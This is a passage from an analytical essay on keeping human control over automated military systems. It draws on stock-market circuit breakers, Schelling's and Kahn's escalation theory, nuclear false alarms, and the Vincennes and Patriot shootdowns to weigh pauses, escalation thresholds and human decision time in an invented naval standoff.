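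But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and other researchers are less sure. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that price swings grew just after trading resumed, although the halts also attracted buyers for the shares that had fallen most and helped to stabilise the market overall. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that he saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working before the halts, and that it would probably have been fine without them. A 15-minute pause could not change the fact that the economy was shutting down, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped.

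CME, the futures exchange, did not receive the automatic signal that stopped the share markets. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand, about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays, even though the institutions wanted to stop together and were already on the phone with each other. A minute's delay would matter a good deal in a military version, because if two navies' missile volleys grew by 5% a second, they would grow almost nineteenfold in that time.

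China's stock market circuit breaker lasted less than a week. The regulator introduced it on 1 January 2016, after a turbulent year for share prices. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7% and the market closed for the day. On 7 January the fall reached 7% one minute after trading resumed, according to DW, the German broadcaster, and the session ended within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that night. Its spokesman said the breaker had not been the main reason for the slump but that its "negative effect" had outweighed its benefits, Fortune reported in *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

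Analysts quoted by Fortune thought the two limits were too low and too close together. Chinese share prices normally moved more than American ones, so a 5% fall was less of an emergency. Anyone still holding shares after the first halt also knew that a fall of another two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. South Korea's limits are wider and further apart. Its breaker had tripped eight times in 2026 by 29 July, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). It tripped again in October, but the country has kept it.

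### Why an approaching halt can speed up a fall

Traders have long suspected that a breaker pulls prices towards its limit, which they call the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and Wang built a mathematical model to explain it. The model has two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other about what a share will eventually pay. Normally the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. If investors with nine-tenths of the wealth think a share is worth $100 and the rest think it is worth $80, the price will be about $98.

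The optimists often borrow money to buy more shares. This is reasonably safe while they can sell at any moment, but during a halt they couldn't sell if bad news came, and they might then be unable to repay. So they have to repay their loans by the time trading stops, which they can do only by selling to the pessimists, who will pay no more than they think the shares are worth. The price at the halt is therefore $80, however little of the market's wealth the pessimists own. The optimists see this coming and start selling earlier, which lowers the price, makes the halt more likely and gives them another reason to sell.

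In this model, a breaker makes the largest daily falls less common, but it makes prices less steady as they fall. A regulator who relies on records from before the market had a breaker will underestimate how often it will trip, and so may set the limit too tight.

The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), compares the model with E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared its next limit, price swings grew at an accelerating rate, further falls became more likely and people traded more, which fits the model. But prices come close to a limit only on frightening days, when one would expect some of this anyway, so the evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence that the nearby limit causes it. The theory would also predict China's second fall, which took one minute, although bad news alone might have caused it.

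A pause in a war could also make both sides fight harder just before it, because it would freeze whatever position each had reached. Suppose both navies in the prime minister's strait know that their systems will stop attacking once the two sides have fired 100 missiles between them. After 90, each admiral has a reason to fire the last ten himself, at the targets he most wants to destroy. Something like this happened on 11 November 1918, when some American units kept attacking until the armistice took effect at 11 a.m., although their commanders knew when it would start. Keeping the limit secret would remove this incentive, but then neither side could count on the other to stop.

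### A proposal for the battlefield

*Preventing a flash war*, a 2025 paper by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes a military circuit breaker. Brown commands an American infantry battalion, Gould is a mathematician, and Hamilton is a former bond trader who teaches at Oxford. They expect armed forces to build software designed to win. Escalating may be such software's best move in each engagement, even though both sides end up worse off if both escalate. They also think a person supervising one side's machines may only delay the escalation, so the breaker has to work on every side at once.

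Their plan starts with a measure of escalation, which they suggest basing on the increase in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would then require every military AI system, whether a weapon or a decision-support system, to contain a breaker tied to this measure. If the measure rose too quickly, all the breakers would trip and temporarily stop or reduce attacks. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening while they decided what to do. They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for the treaty, although an AI treaty would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count chemical shells but would have to take most software on trust. They want the Pentagon to test the idea in simulations first.

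The proposed measure, which counts combatants, fronts and weapon types, would miss the kind of war it is supposed to prevent. Two navies that emptied their magazines in 35 seconds would be firing the same missiles from the same ships throughout, so none of the three counts would rise. But a convoy of minesweepers arriving to clear the shipping lane would count as an increase in combatants. Brown, Gould and Hamilton offer their three factors as examples, so a treaty could add the rate of fire, which would have to be the main factor.

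Keeping surveillance running also creates a problem when the pause ends, because some of the equipment left on finds targets. A market reopens with an auction that finds a price buyers and sellers accept, but two navies that have spent 15 minutes adding to their target lists have no equivalent. If attacks resume automatically, each side may fire at everything it has found. A military breaker would therefore need a different rule for restarting, such as requiring a new order from the prime minister.

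### One side, both sides or a person

"Circuit breaker" can refer to several things. A government can program a limit into its own offensive systems, whatever the enemy does. Harvard's Belfer Center, for example, describes automated warning systems that pause an engagement when they detect signs of risk. Two governments can agree on a pause that binds both, as Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose. A force can also give a person the means to stop a system. Writers on the subject call this a "human circuit breaker", although it is not automatic. The main objections to circuit breakers affect these designs differently.

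| Objection | Limit on one's own attacks | Pause agreed by both sides | Person who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs a battlefield as an exchange runs a market | Little trouble, since a government commands its own forces | Serious | Little trouble, but only one side stops |
| An attacker can stay below the trigger or provoke a halt | Serious | Provoking a halt stops the attacker too | A person may see through the trick, given time |
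| Defences cannot safely stop | Manageable if only attacks stop | Both sides must agree on what counts as an attack | Serious if the switch turns everything off |

Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge the lack of a central authority and accept that a direct copy would be "impractical and ineffective" in combat. They hope to do without a central operator by putting a breaker in every system. But American markets also share a single index, which one company calculates and everybody else receives. In the strait, each breaker would depend on its own side's sensors. If the trigger were 50 drones, and one navy counted 60 while the other, less easily fooled by decoys, counted 40, only the first would stop. The governments would also have to sign the treaty, and CNAS (2022) notes that arms control between states is the exception.

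An attacker who knows the trigger could take the islands in the strait one at a time, slowly enough never to set it off. Or he could send a wave of cheap drones to trip the other navy's breaker, then launch his real attack while that navy's missiles are not firing. The paper proposes that the measure should also cover subtler kinds of aggression, and that defenders could be allowed to respond in proportion. Covering more kinds of aggression would make the measure more complicated and give the two sides more to argue about. Allowing proportionate responses could bring back the original problem, because they would still grow if each side overestimated the attacks on it.

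If a circuit breaker pauses both sides, an attacker gains less by triggering it, because his own systems have to stop too. He might still want to trigger it if he is winning. For example, he could seize an island in the first ten minutes, trigger the breaker and keep the island while diplomats talk.

The third objection is the easiest to answer in principle. Brown, Gould and Hamilton would stop only offensive action, so a ship could go on shooting down incoming missiles throughout a pause. In practice, offence and defence are hard to separate, because some naval missiles can hit both aircraft and ships, and some defensive systems fire back at the launcher. Interception also uses up ammunition. An enemy missile takes nearly three minutes to cross the strait, so a ship that is not allowed to hit the launchers could face five volleys during a 15-minute pause. Brown, Gould and Hamilton admit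 that defenders may suffer "short-term tactical defeats" and think this is worth it if a skirmish does not become a war. That is reasonable if the defeat is a damaged frigate, but a government that expects to lose a city will probably either refuse to sign the treaty or switch the breaker off.

A person controlling the switch can tell a frigate from a city, but this helps only if the switch works. Defense One's 2015 essay *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that the Patriot crews of 2003 had physical access to their batteries and could disable them before they hit more friendly aircraft. A drone far from its operators has to be stopped by radio, which works only if the link is intact and the software still responds to commands. An enemy might also learn to operate the switch and disarm a fleet without firing at it.

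### When to pause alone

Without a treaty, one country has to stop first. *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, another essay in Defense One, imagines two countries whose cyber defences automatically attack the source of any intrusion. One country tries to steal data, the other's software retaliates, and the first country's software retaliates in turn. As the attacks multiply, they cross preset limits that widen the retaliation to new networks, the opposite of what a circuit breaker should do. People on one side might notice early and want to stop, but whichever country stops first is exposed. The essay calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does.

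The prime minister should pause alone when the expected loss from runaway escalation is greater than the expected loss from pausing, or *pC* > *qL*. Here *p* is the chance of runaway escalation, *C* is the loss it would cause, *q* is the chance that the enemy exploits a pause and *L* is what the navy would lose if that happened. The two cases below use invented figures and measure losses in ships.

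| | Uncrewed boats have exchanged fire | An enemy invasion fleet is at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of runaway escalation (*p*) | 10% | 2% |
| Cost of runaway escalation (*C*) | 50 ships | 50 ships |
| Expected cost of carrying on (*pC*) | 5 ships | 1 ship |
| Chance that the enemy exploits a pause (*q*) | 20% | 80% |
| Loss if he does (*L*) | 3 ships | 5 ships |
| Expected cost of pausing (*qL*) | 0.6 ships | 4 ships |
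| Better choice | Pause | Carry on |

The chance of runaway escalation is lower in the invasion because most of the fighting is deliberate, and a pause does not prevent a war the enemy has already chosen. The calculation assumes that a pause removes the risk of runaway escalation completely. If a pause only halves the risk, the gain after the clash of boats is 2.5 ships, still well above 0.6.

After the clash of boats, the prime minister would lose three ships if she paused and the enemy were certain to exploit it, against an expected five if she carried on, so she does not face a prisoner's dilemma. Kennedy seems to have judged his position similarly when he held back unilaterally after the loss of the U-2 in October 1962. In the invasion, however, a pause is a bad choice unless the chance of runaway escalation is above 8%.

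Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance of a flash war from an 8% chance, because no flash war has happened. A government can usually find out more about whether the enemy is ready to exploit a pause, since an invasion fleet is hard to hide. That evidence should carry more weight in the decision than any estimate of runaway escalation. The prime minister would also have to make the decision and give it to the navy before the crisis, because the exchange could be over before she had finished weighing the risks.

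She could reduce the risk by shortening the pause. An enemy who starts a new attack cannot get a missile across the strait in one minute, but she cannot consult her ministers in that time either. A pause that renews itself every minute for as long as the other side holds its fire would give her more time and put fewer ships at risk.

An agreement with the enemy to pause lowers *q*, the chance that the enemy exploits the pause. It would make little difference after the clash of boats, when a unilateral pause is already worthwhile, and the commander of an invasion fleet would not keep to it. A mutual pause is most useful in cases between these two, when both governments want to stop but each is afraid to stop first.

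## Which thresholds should send a decision back to political leaders?

A mutual pause stops both sides' attacks for a while. Leaders may also want to reserve certain steps for themselves, such as the first attack on the enemy's coast, however calm the fighting looks. They can do this with an escalation threshold, which is a limit on the targets, place, volume or duration of attacks that an automated system may not cross without a new decision from higher authority. The prime minister cannot reserve every step, because detailed control can overload communications, as Kennedy's orders to his fleet did in 1962. She has to pick the few steps that could turn the standoff into a different kind of conflict, and whether a step would do so depends largely on how the enemy sees it.

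### Limits that both sides can recognise

Enemies sometimes keep to the same limit without discussing it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling uses simple games to show how. In one, two commanders each want as much territory on a map as possible, but neither wants a clash. Without talking, each draws the line his troops will occupy, and they avoid fighting only if the two lines match. More than half of Schelling's players drew their line along the river. Another 15 players drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them produced a match.

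The river may give one commander less land than the other, but he chooses it anyway because he expects his opponent to expect him to. He also chooses it because the map has only one river but several roads, and if he chose a road, he would have to guess which one his opponent had in mind.

Schelling thinks some limits in real wars hold for the same reason. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas on each other, which he regards as a largely unspoken agreement. "No gas" was a simple limit, whereas "some gas" would have left each side to guess the other's answers about how much, where and against whom. Similarly, a government that sends only aircraft to help an ally can show that it is staying out of the ground war, but once it sends a few soldiers it cannot easily show how many more will follow.

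A limit that enemies find without talking usually has to mark a difference in kind, because one number looks much like the next. Each side has a reason to keep to that limit even when breaking it would bring an advantage, because the two sides may not find another in time.

An obvious limit can still fail if one side does not know that it matters to the other. Historians long assumed that China entered the Korean War in 1950 because American-led forces were approaching the Yalu river, which marked most of Korea's border with China. Later research in Chinese records suggests that the decisive line was the 38th parallel, the old boundary between North and South Korea, much further south. If so, both lines were obvious on the map, but the Americans did not know which one mattered to China.

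In the Kargil war of 1999, India's government let its air force attack Pakistani troops who had seized mountain positions on the Indian side of Kashmir, but forbade pilots to cross the Line of Control that divides the territory. The war stayed small, though the fact that both countries had nuclear weapons may have mattered more than the restriction on pilots. *Threading the Needle* (2025), which examines India's use of conventional force against Pakistan, describes a long dispute about such cases. Some scholars think a nuclear power can win a limited fight because its opponent will not dare to escalate. Others think escalation is too hard to control for anyone to rely on that.

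### An opponent's ladder may have its rungs in a different order

The best-known list of steps in a conflict comes from Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. His book *On Escalation* (1965) describes a ladder of 44 rungs, from manoeuvring short of a crisis to all-out attacks on cities. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, which he co-founded, Kahn calls the ladder a "convenient list" of options and says that a crisis need not follow any particular path up it. He also accepted that a rung's position might depend on history and circumstances.

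Two opponents can therefore disagree about which of two acts is more serious. When NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995, its planners chose to hit one air-defence target with Tomahawk cruise missiles for purely practical reasons. Serb leaders took this as a major escalation because NATO had not used cruise missiles in that war before. Allies can disagree too, as when Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth aircraft during the same campaign because it considered them highly escalatory. American officers saw little political difference between a bomb from an F-117 and the same bomb from an F-16.

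A machine that works from a single scale will miss such differences. In Rivera and colleagues' game, an action scores the same no matter which country takes it or which is watching. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the scores may misjudge the relative importance of different kinds of escalation.

The prime minister's staff could give each action two positions on the ladder, one for how serious her own government thinks it is and one for how serious the enemy probably thinks it is, and use the higher one. The second position would be a guess, preferably made by people who know the enemy country well. Some decisions that reached her would turn out not to matter, but that is much better than letting software take a step that the enemy regards as the start of a larger war.

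### Rules a machine could follow

A ship's computer can compare a position with a boundary, count launches and read a clock, but it cannot reliably apply an order to "avoid provocation". The orders below are for the prime minister's 50-kilometre strait, and the numbers are invented.

| Limit | What the system may do alone | Who decides beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Shoot down missiles and drones heading for a ship; fire at uncrewed boats that attack | The captain, if a crewed ship or aircraft is attacking; the admiral, for other uncrewed targets; otherwise the prime minister |
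| Place | Attack targets at least 5 km short of the middle of the strait | The admiral, up to the middle; the prime minister, beyond it |
| Volume | Fire as many defensive missiles as needed, and 4 offensive ones from the whole fleet | The admiral, up to 12 in all; the prime minister, above 12 |
| Duration | Stay in automatic mode for 2 hours | The admiral, for 2 more hours; the prime minister, after that |
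| Links to nuclear forces | Shoot down weapons heading for a ship | The prime minister, for any attack on a radar, command post, satellite or submarine that serves nuclear forces |

The system may act alone only when an action is within all the limits. If an action exceeds several, the most senior person named has to decide.

The volume limit of four missiles covers the whole fleet because 20 ships with four missiles each could otherwise fire 80. It is a total rather than an hourly rate because four missiles an hour would allow 96 a day. A shared total only works while the ships can exchange data on what they have fired. If jamming cuts the link, each ship has to use a share fixed in advance, so four ships might be allowed to fire one missile each and the other 16 none.

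In Scharre's worst case, a faulty weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. The volume limit would stop it after four offensive missiles, even if nobody noticed the fault, provided the software that counts launches is separate from the software that failed.

The enemy can see some of these limits more easily than others. He will notice the first missile to land on his side of the strait or the first attack on a crewed ship (the step that changed RAND's wargame), but not that the fleet stopped at four missiles when it could have fired five. By Schelling's reasoning, both sides could come to respect the limits on place and type of target. The limits on volume and duration mainly help the prime minister control her own forces.

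The five-kilometre margin exists because an accidental crossing can destroy a limit. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers attacked London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities. Kahn thought that a custom of restraint could seldom be restored once broken. If jamming can push a drone three kilometres off course, a five-kilometre margin should keep that error from becoming an attack on the enemy's side. However, the margin also leaves a strip of sea that the system cannot defend by attacking.

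### Systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

Suppose the enemy has nuclear weapons, and a radar on its coast both guides missiles against the prime minister's ships and warns of nuclear attack. Software that ranks targets by their danger to the fleet will put the radar near the top. Destroying it would protect the ships but also make it harder for the enemy to detect a nuclear attack, and the enemy's leaders could not be sure which of these effects the prime minister wanted.

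Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls strikes like this "incidental attacks" because the attacker damages the enemy's nuclear command system while aiming at its conventional operations. Acton thinks the danger is growing because conventional weapons can now reach more of these systems, the United States increasingly uses the same communications for nuclear and conventional forces, and it has cut back on backup systems since the Cold War.

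In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton gives the example of Russia attacking American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past defences in Europe. This would look to Washington like preparation for nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a similar problem with radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska, which both warn of missile attacks and help shoot missiles down.

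Strategists already had this worry during the Cold War. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) considered a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union in northern Europe. NATO would have routinely hunted Soviet submarines and attacked air-defence radars. But some of those submarines carried nuclear missiles, so Soviet leaders might have feared they were losing their ability to retaliate. Posen argued that unless leaders recognised such pressures and guarded against them, they could make decisions they had never intended.

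These systems need a threshold of their own because the other limits measure the size of an attack, and one missile fired at one radar is a small attack. The enemy may also have little time to work out what the attack means. Acton wrote in 2019 that China seemed to be considering a policy of launching its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, before the warheads land. Under such a policy, leaders who lost their warning radars might fear they had to launch their missiles at once or lose them.

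For fixed sites, the rule can be a list of coordinates that the system may not attack. Errors in the records behind the list can make it wrong, as the strike on the school in Minab showed, and governments do not publish full details of which equipment their nuclear forces use. Submarines and mobile launchers are harder to protect with a list because they move. The Clingendael Institute's *Pathways to Disaster* (2023) reports that Russia has attacked Ukraine from the same locations as its nuclear arsenal, with weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. A drone's camera images may be enough to identify a launcher, but they cannot show whether its missile carries a nuclear warhead.

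So far, attacks on such systems have not led to nuclear war. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is only modestly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and so could not have been preparing a nuclear strike. Russian leaders would have more reason to fear the same attack from the United States.

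Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) recommend starting with measures that each government can take alone. This threshold is one of them, but it has a military disadvantage. In Acton's example, NATO has few troops near the Baltic states, so in a war the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to gain time for reinforcements to arrive. A president who wanted to avoid those strikes would need more troops near the Baltic states beforehand, which Russia would also find provocative.

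### When most alarms are false

A ship can count its own launches accurately. Software has more difficulty telling whether a boat has a crew, whether a launcher belongs to a nuclear unit or whether the enemy has crossed the middle of the strait. Suppose the fleet's sensors produce a million alerts and 1 in 1,000 is a true crossing. Software checks every alert and is right 99% of the time, whether or not the crossing is real.

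The software raises an alarm for 990 of the 1,000 true crossings and for 1% of the other 999,000 alerts, or 9,990. Only about 9% of the 10,980 alarms are genuine. The software is wrong about 1% of alerts, but there are so many harmless alerts that its false alarms outnumber the true crossings.

The staff can set the trigger to go off on weaker evidence or to require stronger evidence. The table uses invented error rates for both settings.

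| Trigger | True crossings caught | Harmless alerts that set it off | True crossings missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99.9% | 5% | 1 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Original | 99% | 1% | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Tight | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |

If the fleet has 1,000 alerts a day, the loose trigger produces about 51 alarms. Checking them at ten minutes each would take an officer eight and a half hours, and after 50 false alarms the officer might well dismiss the real one. The tight trigger produces about two alarms a day but misses one true crossing every five days.

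The right setting depends on what an alarm does. If it only holds the system's fire until a person has checked, ten false alarms for each genuine one may be acceptable. With the original trigger, holding fire is worthwhile as long as missing a true crossing is more than about ten times as bad as a needless delay. But if an alarm allows the fleet to fire back, ten out of every eleven responses will be to something that did not happen. An alarm should therefore send a decision to a person and never give the system more freedom to fire.

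The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on the situation. If 1 alert in 10 were a true crossing, as it might be during a real attack, the original trigger would be correct about 92% of the time. So alarms are least reliable in a quiet standoff, when a mistaken shot could do the most political damage.

A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another detector, also right 99% of the time, examined the 10,980 alarms, it would pass about 980 genuine ones and 100 false ones. This would raise the genuine share to 91%, but the fleet would miss 20 true crossings instead of 10. A heat-sensing camera might make different mistakes from a radar, but a second copy of the same software would not. The enemy can also cause false alarms deliberately, by sending boats almost to the middle of the strait every hour until the staff tighten the trigger or stop paying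 attention.

### Should the enemy know the limits?

If the prime minister announces that her automatic systems will not attack crewed ships or nuclear warning radars, the enemy has less reason to fear a surprise attack and fire first. Announcing which acts would bring a stronger response may deter them. But the enemy also learns from these announcements how far he can go. He could lay mines from crewed boats, knowing the automatic guns would not fire at them, or park his missile launchers next to a protected radar. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Russia keeps nuclear and conventional forces in the same places for economic and administrative reasons, not to deter American strikes. A published exemption would give any country a military reason to keep them together.

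Secret limits deny the enemy these openings, but they do not reassure or deter him either. When the fleet holds its fire, he cannot tell whether it is following a rule, hesitating or malfunctioning.

Schelling noted, however, that a government may gain by refusing to discuss limits. He thought Soviet leaders might do this to make the United States doubt that a nuclear reply to a local attack could stay limited. Refusing can deter an enemy, but only by making a small war look likely to grow, which is dangerous when that enemy is deciding whether to fire first.

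Governments have tried announcing such lines. In 2018 the United States warned that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command systems. Acton thinks the threat was disproportionate and that other countries might dismiss it as bluster, though milder language could help. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and Escalation Risks in Europe* (2023) judged that Russia and NATO seemed to understand each other's red lines over Ukraine, although some risk of nuclear use remained. It also found that Russia's nuclear threats had kept the West from supporting Ukraine sooner and more strongly, so an invader can benefit from declaring limits too.

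The prime minister could publish qualitative limits, such as a ban on firing missiles across the middle of the strait, and keep numerical limits secret. The enemy can see whether her missiles cross that line, so the announcement can become more credible each day the fleet keeps to it. He cannot check a limit of four missiles, and if he knew about it, he could send four cheap boats to use them up before sending a fifth.

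A political leader would not need the enemy to agree to her line. In another of Schelling's games, two players win a prize if they pick the same letter, and one of them suggests a letter just before the referee forbids them to talk. Eight of the nine players who received such a suggestion chose that letter, because there was no other proposal to follow. An enemy who publicly rejects the leader's line still shows that he knows where it is.

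She could also announce that her systems will not cross the line on their own, without promising never to order them across. The enemy then could not treat his side of the strait as completely safe. But he would assume she had ordered any attack across the line, so if a drone crossed it by accident, she would have to convince him quickly that she had not sent it. Schelling advised governments to decide before a war who would send and receive such messages, and through which channel.

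## How much time does a person need to stay in control?

A threshold that sends a decision to a person is useless if that person has no time to decide. The time available is the period from the start of an event until its effect is irreversible, minus the time machines take to detect the event, transmit the warning and carry out the order. The time needed is how long a person takes to notice what is happening, understand it, decide and give the order. The person has control only if the time available is longer than the time needed.

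### A missile 25 kilometres away

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away. The missile will hit in about 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, and in about 28 seconds if it flies at 900. The operator cannot use all of that time. The delays below are invented but plausible.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time to the ship | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
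| Last kilometre, where debris could still hit the ship | −3 | −1 |
| Radar confirms the track | −5 | −5 |
| Warning reaches the operator's screen | −2 | −2 |
| Interceptor launches and reaches the missile | −8 | −8 |
| Left for the operator | 65 seconds | 12 seconds |

Suppose the operator needs 5 seconds to notice the warning, 15 to check that the contact is not a friendly aircraft, 5 to decide and 3 to give the order. These delays total 28 seconds, which leaves 37 seconds to spare against the slower missile but is 16 seconds too long against the faster one. At this pace, a person can respond in time to missiles flying at less than about 560 metres a second. An operator who spends the first 40 seconds looking at another screen will be too late even for the slower missile.

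The deadline also depends on which mistake the operator wants to prevent. He must launch in time to hit the missile if he is to save the ship, but he may be able to stop a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft until the interceptor reaches it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years, notes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight.

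Detecting the missile earlier gives the operator more time. If an aircraft's radar detected missiles as they left the far shore of the prime minister's strait, 50 kilometres from the ship, the operator would have 148 seconds for the slow missile and 39 for the fast one. That is enough time for the operator but still far too little for the prime minister.

### Half an hour of nuclear warning

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two American senators, gives the flight time of a Soviet missile to the United States as about 30 minutes. If satellites take a minute to detect the launch, the warning takes another minute to reach the command posts, and an order to launch in reply takes five minutes to carry out, leaders have 23 minutes to decide before the incoming warheads can destroy their missiles. If a nearby submarine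 fires a missile that takes ten minutes to arrive, they have three minutes.

The Pentagon once telephoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that a warning system had detected a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm, but Odom said the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

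On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed hundreds of Soviet missiles on their way, as UPI (2019) recounts. A technician had put a training tape into the live system. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, the satellites had still not confirmed any launch, and leaders decided against retaliating.

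Another false alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles. The number soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes, bomber crews had orders to start their engines. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defence secretary to Carter, the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles after six minutes, and a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 missiles after twelve.

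The cause was a faulty circuit in a computer that prepared messages for the command posts. These messages went out continuously to test the lines, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The circuit was replacing some of the zeros with twos. Officers suspected an error from the start because the satellites and radars showed no sign of an attack. The command posts were also receiving different numbers, which didn't follow any pattern that a real attack would produce.

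Even so, the emergency conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time missiles launched at 2:26 would have landed. The officers doubted the warning within a few minutes but took much longer to settle the matter formally. The crew of one airborne command post in the Pacific, following the procedure for such a conference, took off after the head of the warning centre had confirmed that there was no threat.

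The same fault recurred three days later, despite a software change meant to catch it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. SAC then told its duty officers that in most circumstances they should check the warning centre's messages against data straight from the sensors before alerting the crews.

In 1983, Stanislav Petrov reported a missile alarm to his Soviet superiors as a malfunction. The account of this incident relies more on his own memory. He later said that he doubted a real American attack would begin with only five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the missiles. He had only minutes to decide and could not be sure the alarm was false.

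In each case people had a second source of information and enough time to consult it. The American system combined satellites, which detect a rocket's heat, with radars, which detect the object itself, so that one kind of error was unlikely to affect both. Officers also consulted senior people in stages. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms reached the next stage, which brought in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and none reached the stage that included the president.

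Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. They were less sure that the officers involved could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. The defence secretary worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a true one.

The deadline matters less to a government whose weapons would survive an attack, since it can wait to see whether the warning is true.

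### Four minutes on the Vincennes

Will Rogers, the captain of USS Vincennes, had about four minutes between learning of a possible threat and firing at Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. General George Crist, who reviewed the official inquiry, thought Rogers really had less than one minute to decide. The inquiry and the reviews appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

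Rogers spent much of the four minutes fighting Iranian gunboats. One of his ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. He left an experienced air-defence officer to deal with the aircraft. When that officer wanted to fire at a range of 20 miles, Rogers waited, because the ship had not picked up the radar signals he expected from a fighter.

The false report that the aircraft was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. His air-defence officer could have corrected it by glancing at his own console, which showed the aircraft climbing. But the officer trusted the sailors calling out the altitude, one of whom was yelling by the end. Medical experts suggested that the crew had become so sure they were facing an F-14 fighter that they rejected information that did not fit.

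Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that the false altitude report was decisive. The aircraft was still heading for the ship, had taken off from an airfield that fighters also used, and had not answered warnings. Crist thought the report "may have been pivotal". Both men were judging their own forces, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible.

Crowe wrote that the ship's Aegis system recorded accurate data but could not identify types of aircraft, which remained a job for people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes beyond the inquiry when it says that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Crowe did fault the large screens in front of the captain, which did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he recommended changing them to help with rapid decisions.

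### Patriot in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired to defend themselves. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

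Hawley explains how an attempt to add a second human check contributed to the next shootdown. Commanders put Patriot launchers on standby so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone had checked again. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare and did not understand that he was giving an order to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired an interceptor, which hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

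The inquiries found faults in the equipment, in what crews did at the time and in what others had decided beforehand.

| | Equipment | People at the time | Earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | May have picked up another aircraft's military identification signal; poor altitude display | Reported a climb as a descent and did not check it | Put an inexperienced officer in a key air-defence post |
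| Tornado | Aircraft's identification equipment failed, probably without warning its crew | Fired without waiting for the track to change | Gave the computer very broad criteria for a hostile missile; trained crews to trust it |
| F/A-18 | Radar interference created a false missile | Ordered launchers to ready without realising they would fire | Kept batteries in automatic mode behind a standby switch |

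The Tornado's crew and the battery's crew both followed their procedures, so blaming either the machine or the human leaves out much of what happened. The battery's own long-range communications were also still on their way from the United States, and the battery had not loaded one set of identification codes.

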